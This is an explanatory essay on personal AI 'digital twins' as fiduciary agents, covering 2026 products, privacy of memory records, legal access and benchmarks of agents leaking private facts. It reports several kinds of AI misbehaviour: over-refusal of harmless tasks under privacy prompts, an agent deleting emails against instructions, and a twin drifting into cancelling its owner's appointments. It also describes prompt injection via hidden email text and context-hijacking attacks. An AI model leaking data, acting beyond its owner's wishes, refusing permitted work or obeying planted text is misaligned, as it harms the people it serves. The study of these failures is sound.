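# Personal digital twins as fiduciary intermediaries: how an AI agent would mediate a person's life, and what could go wrong

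## What a personal digital twin is, and why its role resembles a trustee's

A personal digital twin is an AI agent fitted to one living person, its owner. It predicts what the owner would want and acts on the prediction. It reads the owner's messages, answers some of them in the owner's name, makes bookings, buys things and negotiates prices. No company yet sells a twin that does all of this, but in 2026 several of the largest technology companies released personal agents that do some of it, and millions of people signed up. An agent with that much access to its owner's life can do a lot of good or a lot of harm, and the owner will often struggle to tell which. The comparison with trustees and lawyers is useful because people have long been in a similar position with them.

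### From language model to agent

A twin runs on a language model, as any current chatbot does. A language model is a program that developers train on an enormous amount of text until it predicts fairly well what text comes next. Further training on examples and human ratings teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. The model still only produces text, so to turn it into an agent, a developer adds software that runs it in a loop. The model writes an action, such as opening a calendar or sending a message. The software carries out the action and returns the result to the model as text, and the model then writes the next action. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so anything the agent should remember for months must be stored in notes or in the model's parameters, which change only with more training.

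Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* describes how a personal agent differs from a chatbot in practice. A chatbot waits for a question, while a personal agent also runs on schedules and triggers. The agent can open a website and cancel a subscription instead of just explaining how, but to do so it needs the user's logins and sometimes a credit card. It also builds up a long-running profile of the user.

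The phrase "digital twin" came from engineering, where it means a computational replica of a physical system. An engineer with a digital twin of a particular turbine can monitor the turbine's wear and test a change on the replica before touching the machine. Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, point out that little of this carries over to people. The engineer's twin is a passive model that other systems query, and more accuracy always makes it better.

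The phrase "digital twin", when applied to people, now covers at least three kinds of software. The first is used for research. Andersson and Elmqvist cite work in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed real people and built agents that reproduced their attitudes and behaviour with measurable accuracy. The second stands in for someone who is away, so that colleagues can ask what she thinks of a proposal while she is on leave. Andersson and Elmqvist work on these stand-ins, and they say a stand-in should never impersonate the person or commit actions on her behalf. The third, the personal digital twin, routinely does what they rule out, so its mistakes can do more harm. A wrong answer from a research simulation spoils a data point, and a colleague misled by a stand-in can check when the person returns, but an agent that misunderstands its owner may sign a lease she doesn't want.

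### Lena's three messages

Suppose a woman named Lena rents a flat, works full time, and has a twin with access to her email, calendar and bank account. One Monday three messages arrive. Her dentist wants to move Thursday's check-up to the following week. Her landlord offers to renew her lease for a year at 1,520 euros a month, up from 1,400, and wants an answer by the end of the month. Her brother, whom she has barely spoken to since the spring, asks to borrow 2,000 euros.

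An assistant here means an AI agent with one general character that serves many users and works from what each has told it. It could deal with the dentist using Lena's calendar and perhaps a note that she prefers mornings. The lease is harder. An assistant can look up local rents and draft a counter-offer, but whether Lena should push depends on things she may never have typed anywhere: that she is half thinking of moving away, that she hates haggling, and that she resents overpaying even more. General competence is almost no help with her brother, because what Lena would want to say to him depends on thirty years of family history, and two sensible people in her place might answer in opposite ways. A twin is meant to handle the lease and the brother as well as the dentist.

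### How the idea developed

The idea of software that represents one person is older than the web. *Rise of the Knowmebots* (Whitt, 2025) traces it to a 1988 paper by Bob Kahn and Vint Cerf, two of the engineers who designed the internet. They proposed "Knowbots", programs that a user would send out from a personal library system to search distant databases and bring back results. A trusted class of Knowbots, called "couriers", would look after documents for their rights holders. A Knowbot would have worked on one user's behalf and guarded that user's material, but its job was to fetch information, and it would have decided very little.

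By 2020 voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa were on billions of devices, and the worry had shifted to whose interests they served. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, observed that such products are presented as serving the user's convenience but also gather data, steer purchases and tie people to one company's devices. They called an AI system loyal to the degree that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, disclose those that remain, and put the user's interests first. Whitt later argued that an agent needs both the capability to do things for someone and a relationship that entitles it to represent them. An agent with only the capability risks becoming a "double agent" (a term he takes from the security writer Bruce Schneier), which appears to work for the user but covertly works for someone else.

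Neither proposal requires the agent to resemble its user. The independent writer Gwern Branwen argues that it should, and makes the fullest case for a twin over an assistant. *Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) proposes language models that emulate a single user's personality, values and preferences, so that the user decides what is worth doing and a staff of agents does it. Gwern argues partly from incentives, since he thinks chatbot companies stand to gain more by replacing workers than by making them stronger. His more original argument is about character. A general assistant has to be ready to serve anyone, for any purpose, and can only work out whom it is serving and why from the text in its context window. Some user somewhere could legitimately ask it to email a file of passwords to a stranger, so it has weak grounds for refusing. On this view, a model trained to be Lena would treat the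 same instruction the way Lena treats a phishing email, as a message from someone else.

Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. An agent acting for another person, the principal, has aims of their own and usually knows more about what they are doing than the principal does, so the principal must either supervise or trust them. Gwern proposes narrowing the gap between the two. If the agent shares Lena's aims and her reasons for them, she has less to supervise. He would narrow the gap by continually training the model's parameters on its owner's writings and corrections, whereas today's products mostly add notes to the context window. He also sets three principles he would not compromise: the twin should strengthen its owner and never replace them for someone else's benefit, put no pressure on the owner that doesn't come from the owner, and help the owner develop.

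Gwern claims only that this "weakly" solves the principal-agent problem, and he should have given that qualifier more weight in the rest of his essay. He writes that a Guardian Angel is trustworthy because it by definition shares its principal's values, but an actual twin may not fully meet that definition. If Lena's twin matches her on 95 of 100 decisions, she doesn't know in advance which five it will decide differently. Gwern also presents the resistance to planted instructions as speculation, rates his confidence in the whole proposal as "possible", and in 2026 was still exploring a first prototype trained on his own writing. So far, the case for a twin rests on argument and some research supporting its components, and nobody has shown a working example.

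### The personal agents of late 2026

The products people can use now arrived within a few months of one another. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, at first in the United States and Canada. It shops, books travel, tidies mailboxes, fills in forms and can phone American businesses to arrange a haircut. Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people had set up accounts by late October. The number of accounts somewhat overstates regular use. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put daily use at around 25% of users and named shopping as the most common purpose. Muse reached Britain in November.

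Instinct, from a one-year-old startup of the same name, takes instructions by text message and admits users by invitation or from a waitlist. It checks people in for flights, looks for tickets to sold-out concerts and arranges dinners. The company told Hindustan Times that about half of those who sign up still use it weekly after the first month, and that about 40% connect a credit card within three weeks. Both figures are probably higher than they would be among the general public, because the users are hand-picked.

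OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. When it has no task, it does background research in a read-only mode. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that it cannot send messages or change anything in this mode. On 21 October, Anthropic announced Claude Duet, which is aimed at professionals and small-business owners and was open at first only to a waitlist of American subscribers. It checks the user's accounts every few hours and sends a morning briefing with draft replies. Google describes Gemini Spark as a personal agent that runs around the clock, but The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result* judged in October that it still lacked many of Muse's abilities.

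OpenAI markets its dots as something like a digital twin. The Japanese version of its announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), has a heading that translates roughly as "Dots that become your other self", and the text promises that a dot will learn its user's preferences and way of thinking. This is the company's description of its own product, and supporting it would require comparing a dot's choices with the ones its user would have made.

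The way these agents are built suggests otherwise. Duet runs on Claude Opus 5.5, a model that Anthropic also offers through its ordinary Claude service, according to Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*. Only the saved memories, settings and connected accounts around the model are specific to the individual. These may be enough to predict which restaurant Lena would choose, but they seem inadequate for dealing with her brother's message. Anthropic acknowledges in CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* that Duet can misjudge urgency, and what counts as urgent depends on the person. Gwern, who wants the person trained into the model, knows of no product that he would accept as a Guardian Angel.

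The agents also have less freedom than a twin would. Meta says Muse needs its user's approval before it sends an email or buys anything (The Paypers, *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners*, 2026). Duet asks before it sends messages or pays, and Anthropic bars it from trading stocks or moving money between accounts even when the user agrees (The Indian Express, *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent*). By Gwern's standards, a rule that overrides the owner's wishes is a defect, but it seems sensible for a product whose judgement nobody has tested for long. Even so, 2026's products are better described as assistants with long memories and wide access than as early twins, and they mainly show how readily people grant that access.

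### Why the role resembles a trustee's

Gwern tried to phone his great-aunt before a trip and found her voicemail full day after day. Her daughter eventually explained that this was deliberate. After so many phone scams, his great-aunt no longer trusted herself with her own calls and screened everything through her daughter. Gwern expects to need the same protection himself before long. But the daughter now decides who gets through, and her mother has little way to check whom she turns away. Her mother has also stopped defending herself because she relies on her daughter.

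In law, a fiduciary is someone who has discretion over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. The relationship involves discretion, vulnerability and reliance, and all three are present in a trust. Suppose a grandfather leaves money in trust for a ten-year-old girl. The trustee has discretion over how to invest the money and when to pay for what. The girl is vulnerable because a foolish or dishonest choice could lose all the money, and she probably wouldn't notice until it was too late. Her family relies on the trustee because her parents, knowing the money is there, save nothing else for her education. The same elements are present when an adult hires a lawyer, even though she chose him and can dismiss him. She tells him things the other side would want to know, and she leaves much of the case to him because she couldn't judge it well herself. A car dealer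 may also know far more than his customer, but he isn't normally a fiduciary, because both understand that he is selling and the customer makes the decision. The law requires more than honesty from fiduciaries, and their main duties are loyalty and care.

Lena's twin fits this description better in some tasks than in others. Moving a check-up involves almost no discretion. Negotiating the lease involves a good deal, since the twin knows what her landlord would most like to know, which is how much she would pay to avoid moving. Requiring her approval narrows the discretion without removing it. Lena can reject a reply the twin has drafted, but the twin also compiles her morning briefing, and she can't object to omissions she doesn't know about. Arnold & Porter's *Your eDiscovery Playbook Should Account For Employees’ AI Agents* (2026), a law firm's note for employers, describes how much information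 such an agent can hold. Its history can bring email, calendar and finances together in sequence, often alongside the user's own instructions, which the firm regards as richer evidence than the separate accounts would supply.

In 2020, Aguirre and colleagues compared a loyal AI to doctors and lawyers and argued that it could surpass a human fiduciary, because it presumably has no salary or pride of its own to protect. That removes one source of conflict but leaves another, because a twin, unlike a human trustee, has a company behind it that can change its judgement overnight with a software update. A twin also cannot pay damages or lose a licence, so any legal duty would have to fall on some person or firm. The comparison therefore describes the twin's position, but does not show that the software, or the company that runs it, can meet the obligations that normally come with that position.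 The twin's likeness to Lena does not show this either, since trustees rarely resemble their beneficiaries and people often choose them because they are steadier.

### Three ways the arrangement can fail

Capture means the twin comes to serve someone other than its owner, either its provider (the company that builds, hosts or can change it) or an outsider. Lena's twin might advise her to accept 1,520 euros because the letting platform pays the provider a fee for each renewal. Or the landlord's email might contain a line that Lena can't see but the twin reads as an instruction to accept.

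An owner becomes dependent on the twin when she loses the ability, or the practical freedom, to manage without it. This can happen even if nobody acts badly. Suppose Lena's twin tactfully replies to her brother on her behalf for two years. When he turns up at her door, she does not know what she is supposed to have told him, and she has lost the habit of talking to him. She could switch the twin off, but it holds the only full record of what she and her brother have agreed.

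A misaligned twin pursues something its owner does not want, even though nobody has captured it. Lena grumbles whenever an appointment breaks up her working day but never complains about a cancelled one. The twin learns from this to keep her days clear. It agrees to every postponement the dentist proposes and suggests a few of its own, and after eighteen months she has not had a check-up.

The three are worth distinguishing mainly because their remedies differ. Barring providers from taking fees would not help Lena and her brother, and a twin that understood her perfectly could still follow a planted instruction. But the causes can look identical to Lena. If the twin accepts the higher rent, she may be unable to tell whether it was swayed by a commission, followed hidden text in an email, or misjudged how much she minds moving. Andersson and Elmqvist describe the same problem for a colleague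 who doubts a stand-in's answer. The software may have a poor picture of the person, the model may have malfunctioned, or the colleague may never have known the person's real view. Lena should have an advantage over that colleague because the views are her own, but it is a limited one because she had not yet made up her mind about the lease.

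## What the twin knows about its owner, and what it may pass on

To judge how much Lena minds moving, her twin has to know a great deal about her. Its context record, everything it stores or has learned about her, would include her messages, calendar, location, purchases, bank statements and health records, and perhaps recordings of her voice. It would also include conclusions Lena never wrote down, such as that she gives way when people press her. The twin needs this record to help her, but her landlord would also find it useful.

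### What goes into the record

Bill Nguyen, an entrepreneur in Atlanta, has put more into such a record than most people would. Semafor reported in April 2026 that he had built a proxy for himself by running models from several companies together. The system soon prompted him for his Slack messages, calendars, call logs and location history. It also prompted him for his computer's change logs, which give some idea of how he works through a problem, and for his voice, because transcripts don't capture sarcasm or annoyance. It listens to his conversations with his three children and suggests parenting advice.

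The system now holds information that Nguyen never gave it. He says it detected that he pauses and then speaks quickly when he is close to a breakthrough. He says it also inferred that what he really disliked about his job was having to perform for other people, which he hadn't realised. These are one enthusiast's reports about a system he built himself, and an insight can seem right and still be wrong. But language models can infer a lot from much less material. *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, guessed personal attributes of Reddit users from their posts. Its first guess was correct 84% of the time, and the right answer was among its top three guesses 95.1% of the time. So even if Lena leaves a fact out of the record, the twin may infer it.

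### Where the knowledge sits

The twin can keep a fact about Lena in its context window, in a store it searches, or in the model's parameters. The choice affects what the twin forgets and what Lena can inspect or delete.

Some products paste everything they have saved about a user into the context window at the start of each conversation. Lena could read that text and delete a line, and the next conversation would start without it. But Gwern points out that even a window of millions of tokens (words or parts of words) is too small for a lifetime of emails, calendar entries and books. When the window fills up, the software condenses older text to make room, and it can drop something important. Gwern cites a user whose agent deleted emails after the software dropped the instruction not to.

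A searched store has room for everything, but the model receives only what the search returns. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six such memory systems kept three details (a service, a place and a date). One system, LangMem, writes short entries based on each conversation, and its store contained all three details in only 60.2% of trials. Another, Mem0, stored all three in 99.7% of trials, but its search found them in only 64.8%. Lena could open a store like this and delete an entry, but the fact might survive in a summary the software wrote later.

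Knowledge in the weights is the hardest to inspect. Training spreads a fact across billions of numbers, so the only way to find out what the model has learned about Lena's brother is to question it. Its answers are also unreliable, because a model that has learned "A is B" in training may fail to answer when asked about B. Gwern notes that models use a fact less well when they were trained on it than when it is in the context window. Deleting a fact is harder still, and researchers often struggle to make a model unlearn something.

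Training can also make a model less discreet. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) argues that harmless training, such as training a model to be more helpful, can make it worse at judging which stored details belong in which setting. In the paper's example, a model mentions an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Gwern's twin would train continually on its owner's material, so somebody would have to keep checking that it stayed discreet.

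Gwern would also keep the original material outside the model, in what he calls an append-only log, a chronological list of text snippets that the software adds to but never rewrites. It includes every command and its result, every question to the owner, every answer and every document. The owner can use the log to retrain the twin at any time or to train a newer model. A bad summary can't destroy the original, and Lena could look for the entry behind a mistaken belief. The drawback is that entries stay in the log permanently. If Lena's brother asked her to erase what he told her about his debts, she would have to break the append-only rule and then retrain the twin from the edited log to get the debts out of its weights.

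### What the pieces reveal together

Keeping sensitive messages out of the record may not protect Lena, and an example from Yang and colleagues shows why. A user asks an agent to note the date of an appointment. In another session she mentions the code she used to book it, and the agent later finds a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. No single session reveals that she is in counselling, but the agent can infer it by combining them. When she then asks for a packing list for the appointment, the agent may mention the counselling.

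The researchers built 288 synthetic cases like this one, each ending with an ordinary task that did not require the secret. They told the model not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. They counted a case as a disclosure if at least two of three answers stated the whole secret, including the person, the service, the place and the date. Between 5.9% and 13.9% of cases met this standard, depending on the memory system. When the model read the complete history instead, 22.9% did, so the memory systems disclosed fewer secrets partly because they had lost some of the information.

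These rates come from a small model that completed about a fifth of the tasks at best, so they are a poor guide to what a leading consumer agent would do. Another test in the same paper matters more for the design of a twin. The researchers removed the references that connected one session to another but left every sensitive detail visible, and this alone could change whether the model stated the secret. A filter that checks entries one at a time for sensitive words would miss this problem. Lena's record might contain a job advert from another city, a question about notice periods and a one-way train ticket. Each entry reveals little on its own, but her landlord could infer from all three that she may be leaving.

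The record also describes people who never agreed to be in it. Lena's brother wrote to her about his money troubles, and a company's data centre now holds a copy. Her employer is in a similar position. Arnold & Porter warn that an employee who connects a work calendar to a personal agent copies the substance of her meetings into its memory. The employer may be unable to retrieve that copy, because it is in the employee's own account.

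*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias et al., 2026) argues that nobody should own a model of a person outright. It proposes giving the person represented enforceable rights to inspect, correct, export and delete the model, and denying access to employers, insurers, relatives and state agencies whose only justification is that the model exists. This would protect Lena fairly well, but her brother less well. Her twin has to model him too, to predict how he will take her answer. If he had the same right to inspect that model, he could read everything Lena has said about him.

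### Home, cloud or attested hardware

Most of the personal agents released in 2026 run in their provider's cloud. Meta says that each Muse user gets an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a data centre), with passwords in separate secure storage. But an outside researcher found a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's machine, with its emails and files. Meta rated the flaw third-highest on its five-point severity scale, according to Hindustan Times. Isolation doesn't keep out the provider's own contractors either. In a test enabled for half of Meta's employees, human contractors quietly placed some of Muse's phone calls. Employees objected that sensitive information could leak to call centres, and Meta withdrew the feature for now.

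Lena could instead keep the twin on a computer in her flat. Gwern doubts that this would suit many people, because thieves and relatives can get at a home computer, fires and floods destroy houses, and hardly anyone wants to maintain a server. Christopher Ott, a lawyer quoted by Semafor, points out that even a locally hosted model relies on outside services for searches and payments, and each of these leaves a log. Nguyen's system ordered a powerful desktop computer for itself, but it had been built on models from several outside companies.

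Gwern prefers rented servers with hardware that can prove what software it is running, a technique called remote attestation. A chip in the server measures the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that never leaves the chip. Lena's device checks the signed result against the version she trusts, and only then sends the key that unlocks her record. If the design works, the company that runs the data centre can't read the data inside. Gwern thinks a designer should plan for a twin that costs more than $1,000 a month at mid-2026 prices, which would rule it out for most people.

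Attestation shows that the expected software is running, but not that the software is safe. An attacker could still exploit a flaw in it, or steal the record by planting text for the twin to read. Even without an attack, the twin could tell the landlord too much.

### Who can compel access

Gwern's main objection to the ordinary cloud is that the third-party doctrine, a rule in US law, "destroys all privacy rights" there. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, but under this doctrine courts have long made an exception for records that people hand to a company. Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026) traces the doctrine to *Smith v. Maryland*, a 1979 ruling that people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to others. If the doctrine covers everything a twin's provider holds,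 the Constitution would not require police to get a warrant for Lena's record.

That was an overstatement when he wrote it, and is a larger one now. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of a phone's location history from a phone company. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains how *Chatrie v. United States* extended this to a few hours of location history. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones in a certain area at a certain time. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that this was a search, even though Okello Chatrie had opted into Google's location history. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that phone users don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone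 users do", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

A twin's record contains location history, so the ruling seems to cover part of it. Kagan's reasoning could cover more if letting an agent read one's email comes to count as ordinary. But the Court ruled only on location, and ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) notes that it left other important questions to lower courts. Police can also still get the record with a warrant, and the Court sent Chatrie's case back for a lower court to decide whether the warrant there was reasonable.

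For most people, a lawsuit is probably a more likely way for strangers to see the record. In American civil cases, each side must hand over relevant documents that it possesses or controls, a process called discovery. Arnold & Porter point out that a personal agent's record doesn't separate work from private life. A morning briefing might rank a client deadline next to a child's doctor's appointment, and if the deadline is relevant to the case, the other side gets the appointment too. When an agent asks permission before acting, its log also shows what it told the user, what she approved and when.

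A record that the owner deletes may still be kept. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in a copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. In *United States v. Heppner*, decided in February 2026, Judge Rakoff held that legal privilege did not protect 31 documents a defendant had produced with a consumer AI tool, and that the tool's privacy policy left him no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. The defendant had also given up privilege over his lawyers' advice by typing it into the tool. Arnold & Porter note that the ruling depended heavily on the tool's consumer terms, so a business contract might lead to a different result. Personal agents, however, are nearly always consumer products. An agent that sorts its owner's inbox may read her lawyer's emails without her pasting anything, and no court has yet decided whether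 that gives up privilege.

*Chatrie* is about when police must justify looking at a company's records, and the privilege ruling in *Heppner* is about what a person can keep out of a case, so the two are compatible. The same record could be protected from a police officer without a warrant but available to the other side's lawyers. Attested hardware would mainly change who is ordered to hand over the record, because a provider that can't read it can't hand it over, but a court can still order the owner to do so.

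### What the twin may tell a landlord

When information leaves the record, the twin will usually have sent it, and courts and thieves will rarely be involved. Lena can't prevent mistakes by marking some facts as secret, because the twin has to tell her dentist about her medication and her landlord about her income, and neither needs to know both. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which she set out in a 2004 article, fits better here. On her view, information flows properly when it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared it.

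*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) lists five things one has to know to judge a flow of information: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms of transmission, for example that the recipient will keep the information confidential or will share something similar in return. Changing any of these can make a proper flow improper.

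Suppose Lena's landlord asks for proof of income before he renews the lease. Landlords often do, so her twin may send him a payslip, on the understanding that he will use it only to check that she can pay the rent. If he forwards it to an insurance salesman, he has broken those terms and added a recipient, although the document hasn't changed. If the twin sends him a prescription instead, the type of information is wrong for a landlord.

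It also matters whom the information is about. The twin shouldn't tell the landlord that Lena can't afford 1,520 euros because her brother needs to borrow 2,000. Her brother confided that in her, not in her landlord. The twin should also keep quiet about Lena's thoughts of moving away. They concern only her and bear directly on the lease, but people normally keep such plans to themselves when they are bargaining.

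The theory works only to the extent that people agree on the norms, and they often disagree. It isn't obvious, for example, whether a tenant should tell her landlord that her boyfriend stays four nights a week. Bagdasarian and colleagues acknowledge that defining privacy norms is an open problem, and they avoid it by giving the agent a simple directive, such as to share only what helps with the task. Lena's twin would need a more personal directive, since people differ in how much they are willing to tell a landlord.

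### How often agents share too much

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, tested whether models with long memories respect these norms. They invented ten people with an average of 147 facts each, covering money, health, relationships and other parts of life. They then asked models to write messages for tasks such as applying for a bank loan, with all of that person's facts in the context window. Another model checked which facts each message revealed. They ran every task five times and counted a private fact as leaked if it appeared even once in a message where it didn't belong. They also measured how many of the facts needed for a task were included in the message.

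| Model | Private facts leaked at least once | Needed facts shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

GPT-4o leaked the least but also shared the fewest needed facts. GPT-5 usually picked the right area of life but gave too much detail. When it wrote to a financial aid office, it shared 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed and leaked 14.3% of those the office didn't need.

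The leaks also accumulated across tasks. With one attempt per task, GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of private facts after one task and 9.6% after forty. With five attempts per task, the total reached 25.1%, because repeating the same request led it to leak different facts. If a model reveals a fact with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it reveals the fact at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A twin with a 1% chance of mentioning Lena's medication in any one message would have about a 33% chance of mentioning it at least once in forty. Since a twin might send forty messages in a week, a leak rate that looks acceptable in a single test could still be far too high.

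The test's exact figures are uncertain, partly because GPT-5, one of the models being tested, decided which facts were private, rather than people. It judged each case while imitating people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept only the cases where all three judgments agreed. That should leave mostly clear violations. But *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that so many labels are missing from the published data that the results are hard to reproduce.

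*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) also found leaks when it tested agents on 246 tasks on copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a site for programmers. In one task, the agent had to comment on some code after reading a chat that also mentioned a colleague's coming absence. Leak rates ranged from about 10% for an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 46% for one built on GPT-4o-mini. A privacy instruction with worked examples reduced the range to 6–18%, but the agents then completed slightly fewer tasks, mostly because they refused harmless ones. Leaks were most common when agents wrote long texts. At least one model leaked something in 89 of the 96 tasks that called for a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list.

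Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked the models directly whether it would be acceptable to share each sensitive detail, and concluded that a model's answers make it look much more careful than it is. Their comparison exaggerates the gap, because the figures they print for the agents' behaviour match the paper's task-success scores, not its privacy scores. Against the privacy scores, GPT-4o-mini still does much better when asked (89%) than when acting (54%). But GPT-4 Turbo hardly differs, and two Llama models behaved more carefully than their answers suggested. Lena would learn little by asking her twin what it would tell her landlord, because the answer could make it seem either more or less careful than it is.

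The models in both of these tests are now old. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 newer ones in a simulated workspace with a messenger, a calendar, a to-do list and three other apps. Each of the 117 scenarios specified what the agent's message had to include and what it had to leave out. On average, the agents leaked in 67.9% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% and included everything required in 81.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything required in 96.6% but leaked in 98.3%. GPT-5.4 appeared nearly as discreet as Opus, leaking in 18.8%, but it refused 41.9% of the requests.

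A user would probably meet far fewer leaks than this, because Goel and Gurevych used a search program to find everyday requests on which other models leaked. They advise using the rates to compare agents, not as forecasts. The differences are large enough to matter to anyone choosing a model for a twin, and an agent's success at its tasks was a poor guide to how often it leaked.

In a smaller trial, the agents had to operate the apps themselves. One user asked for a quick message telling Nora, who wanted a status update, what was left on the to-do list. Opus 4.7 sent Nora all twelve items, including the vet, the plumber and the dry-cleaner. The request was ambiguous, and a hurried human assistant might have done the same. Opus leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message, but 14 runs are too few to give a reliable rate.

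It is less clear whether instructions can fix the problem. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that when they told models to be careful about privacy, the models tended to share either everything or nothing. Goel and Gurevych had more success by making the agent first write down who the recipient was and what would be appropriate to share with that person. Across three models, this cut the leak rate among attempted tasks from 51.7% to 16.2% and raised the share of messages that included everything required from 63.2% to 86.3%. Their newer models may explain some of the difference, and thinking about a particular recipient may also work better than general caution. But they didn't test long-term memory, which a twin would build up over years.

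Training may help more than instructions. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a training method that kept a small model's leaks on CIMemories below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% without it. It is not yet clear whether the method works as well in the much larger models behind consumer agents.

All of these tests check for private facts in the text, but a memory can influence a message without appearing in it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tested whether an observer could tell from a model's routine writing which memories had been in its context window. In one example, the observer did better than chance even though the text never discussed the memory. If Lena's twin has a memory that she dreads moving, its letter to the landlord may sound a little too accommodating, and a landlord using a good language model might notice the tone.

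### Dividing the twin

One way to limit leaks is to show the agent less. Bagdasarian and colleagues designed AirGapAgent, which does this by splitting the agent into two models. Lena would state the task before the twin contacted anyone. One model, the minimiser, would read the task and her whole record and select what the task required. The other would talk to the landlord and see only that selection. The landlord's messages would never reach the minimiser, so he couldn't use them to get more of her record released. If the conversation required other information, the twin would have to ask Lena.

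The researchers tested the design against what they call context hijacking, in which the other side invents a situation that seems to justify disclosure. In one attack, the other side claims that aliens have invaded and that the user's data will help save Earth. An ordinary agent built on Google's Gemini Ultra protected 94% of private data without the attack and 45% with it, while the split agent protected 97%. The setting was simple, though, because the other side asked only one question and the record was a list of labelled fields such as "dietary restrictions".

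Filters have done worse on messier material. Zharmagambetov and colleagues used a model to clean up the user's data before it reached the agent, and found the results unsatisfactory. The data were long chats and email threads that mixed useful and private details, as most people's inboxes do. Goel and Gurevych tried a filter that removed private items from finished drafts. It cut leaks from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of messages that included everything required fell from 63.3% to 22.5%, because the filter had no information about the task.

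The division also has to limit what each part of the twin can access. *GapLeak* (2026) distinguishes between what an agent has permission to use and what it can reach. When an agent lacked information it needed for its goal, it searched sources it wasn't supposed to use, and a manipulated website could then get it to reveal what it had found. Telling agents to use only what was necessary reduced the leaks but didn't eliminate them, and the agents completed fewer tasks. The part of Lena's twin that writes to her landlord should therefore have no login for her health records.

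Lena could go further and use separate twins for her home, her health and her family, which would make it harder to combine a clue in one with a clue in another. But the entries in a memory often depend on one another. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* gives the example of a profile that names its subject at the start and later calls him only "he". If one of the later entries were moved to another twin, it might no longer be clear whom it was about.

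A twin with less knowledge also gives worse advice. Whether Lena should sign for another year depends on the job advert and the train ticket, and a twin that sees only the lease and local rents is only an assistant. A minimiser could pass on the one relevant fact, that she may leave within the year, but it would have to read everything to find it. Lena could also tell the lease twin herself, but she would first have to realise that her vague thoughts of moving matter to the lease, and she wanted a twin partly to notice such connections.

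## How the twin learns to copy its owner, and how good the copy is

A context record shows what Lena has said and done, but her twin has to predict what she would do next, often in a situation she has never faced. A developer can describe her in a prompt, look up similar past cases, train the model on her writing, keep training it over time, or have it ask her questions. Most of the evidence about how well twins copy people comes from describing the person in a prompt, which is also the cheapest method.

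### Describing the owner in a prompt

The developer puts a description of Lena into the context window and tells the model to answer as she would. The description can be a paragraph, a set of questionnaire answers or a long interview. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. To predict how a participant would answer a question, the researchers gave the model that person's whole transcript along with the question.

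Most of the transcript was dispensable. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, the model's accuracy on a large social survey fell by only 2.3 percentage points. The interviews stated the answer to about one in ten survey questions. For about another four in ten, they gave some basis for inferring it, for instance that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the rest, the model had to rely largely on what it knew about people in general. Where the description of Lena leaves gaps, her twin will tend to answer as a typical woman of her age and city would.

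Gwern thinks text in the context window mainly helps a model find which of the patterns it learned in training fits the case. If none of them fits Lena, he thinks more examples of her behaviour won't help much. He reports that giving a chatbot 100,000 tokens of his own prose doesn't make it write like him. This is one writer's experience, and he also notes that OpenAI deliberately stops its chatbots from imitating named authors, so part of the failure may be due to company policy.

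### Looking up past examples

If Lena's history is too long for the context window, the twin can search it for similar cases. When the landlord's offer arrives, for example, it looks up how she dealt with the last rent increase. This method needs an archive of her decisions, preferably with her reasons. Park and colleagues' original system included a variant of it. A model first wrote notes on each participant from the viewpoints of a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer. For each new question, the system then retrieved the notes written from the most relevant viewpoint.

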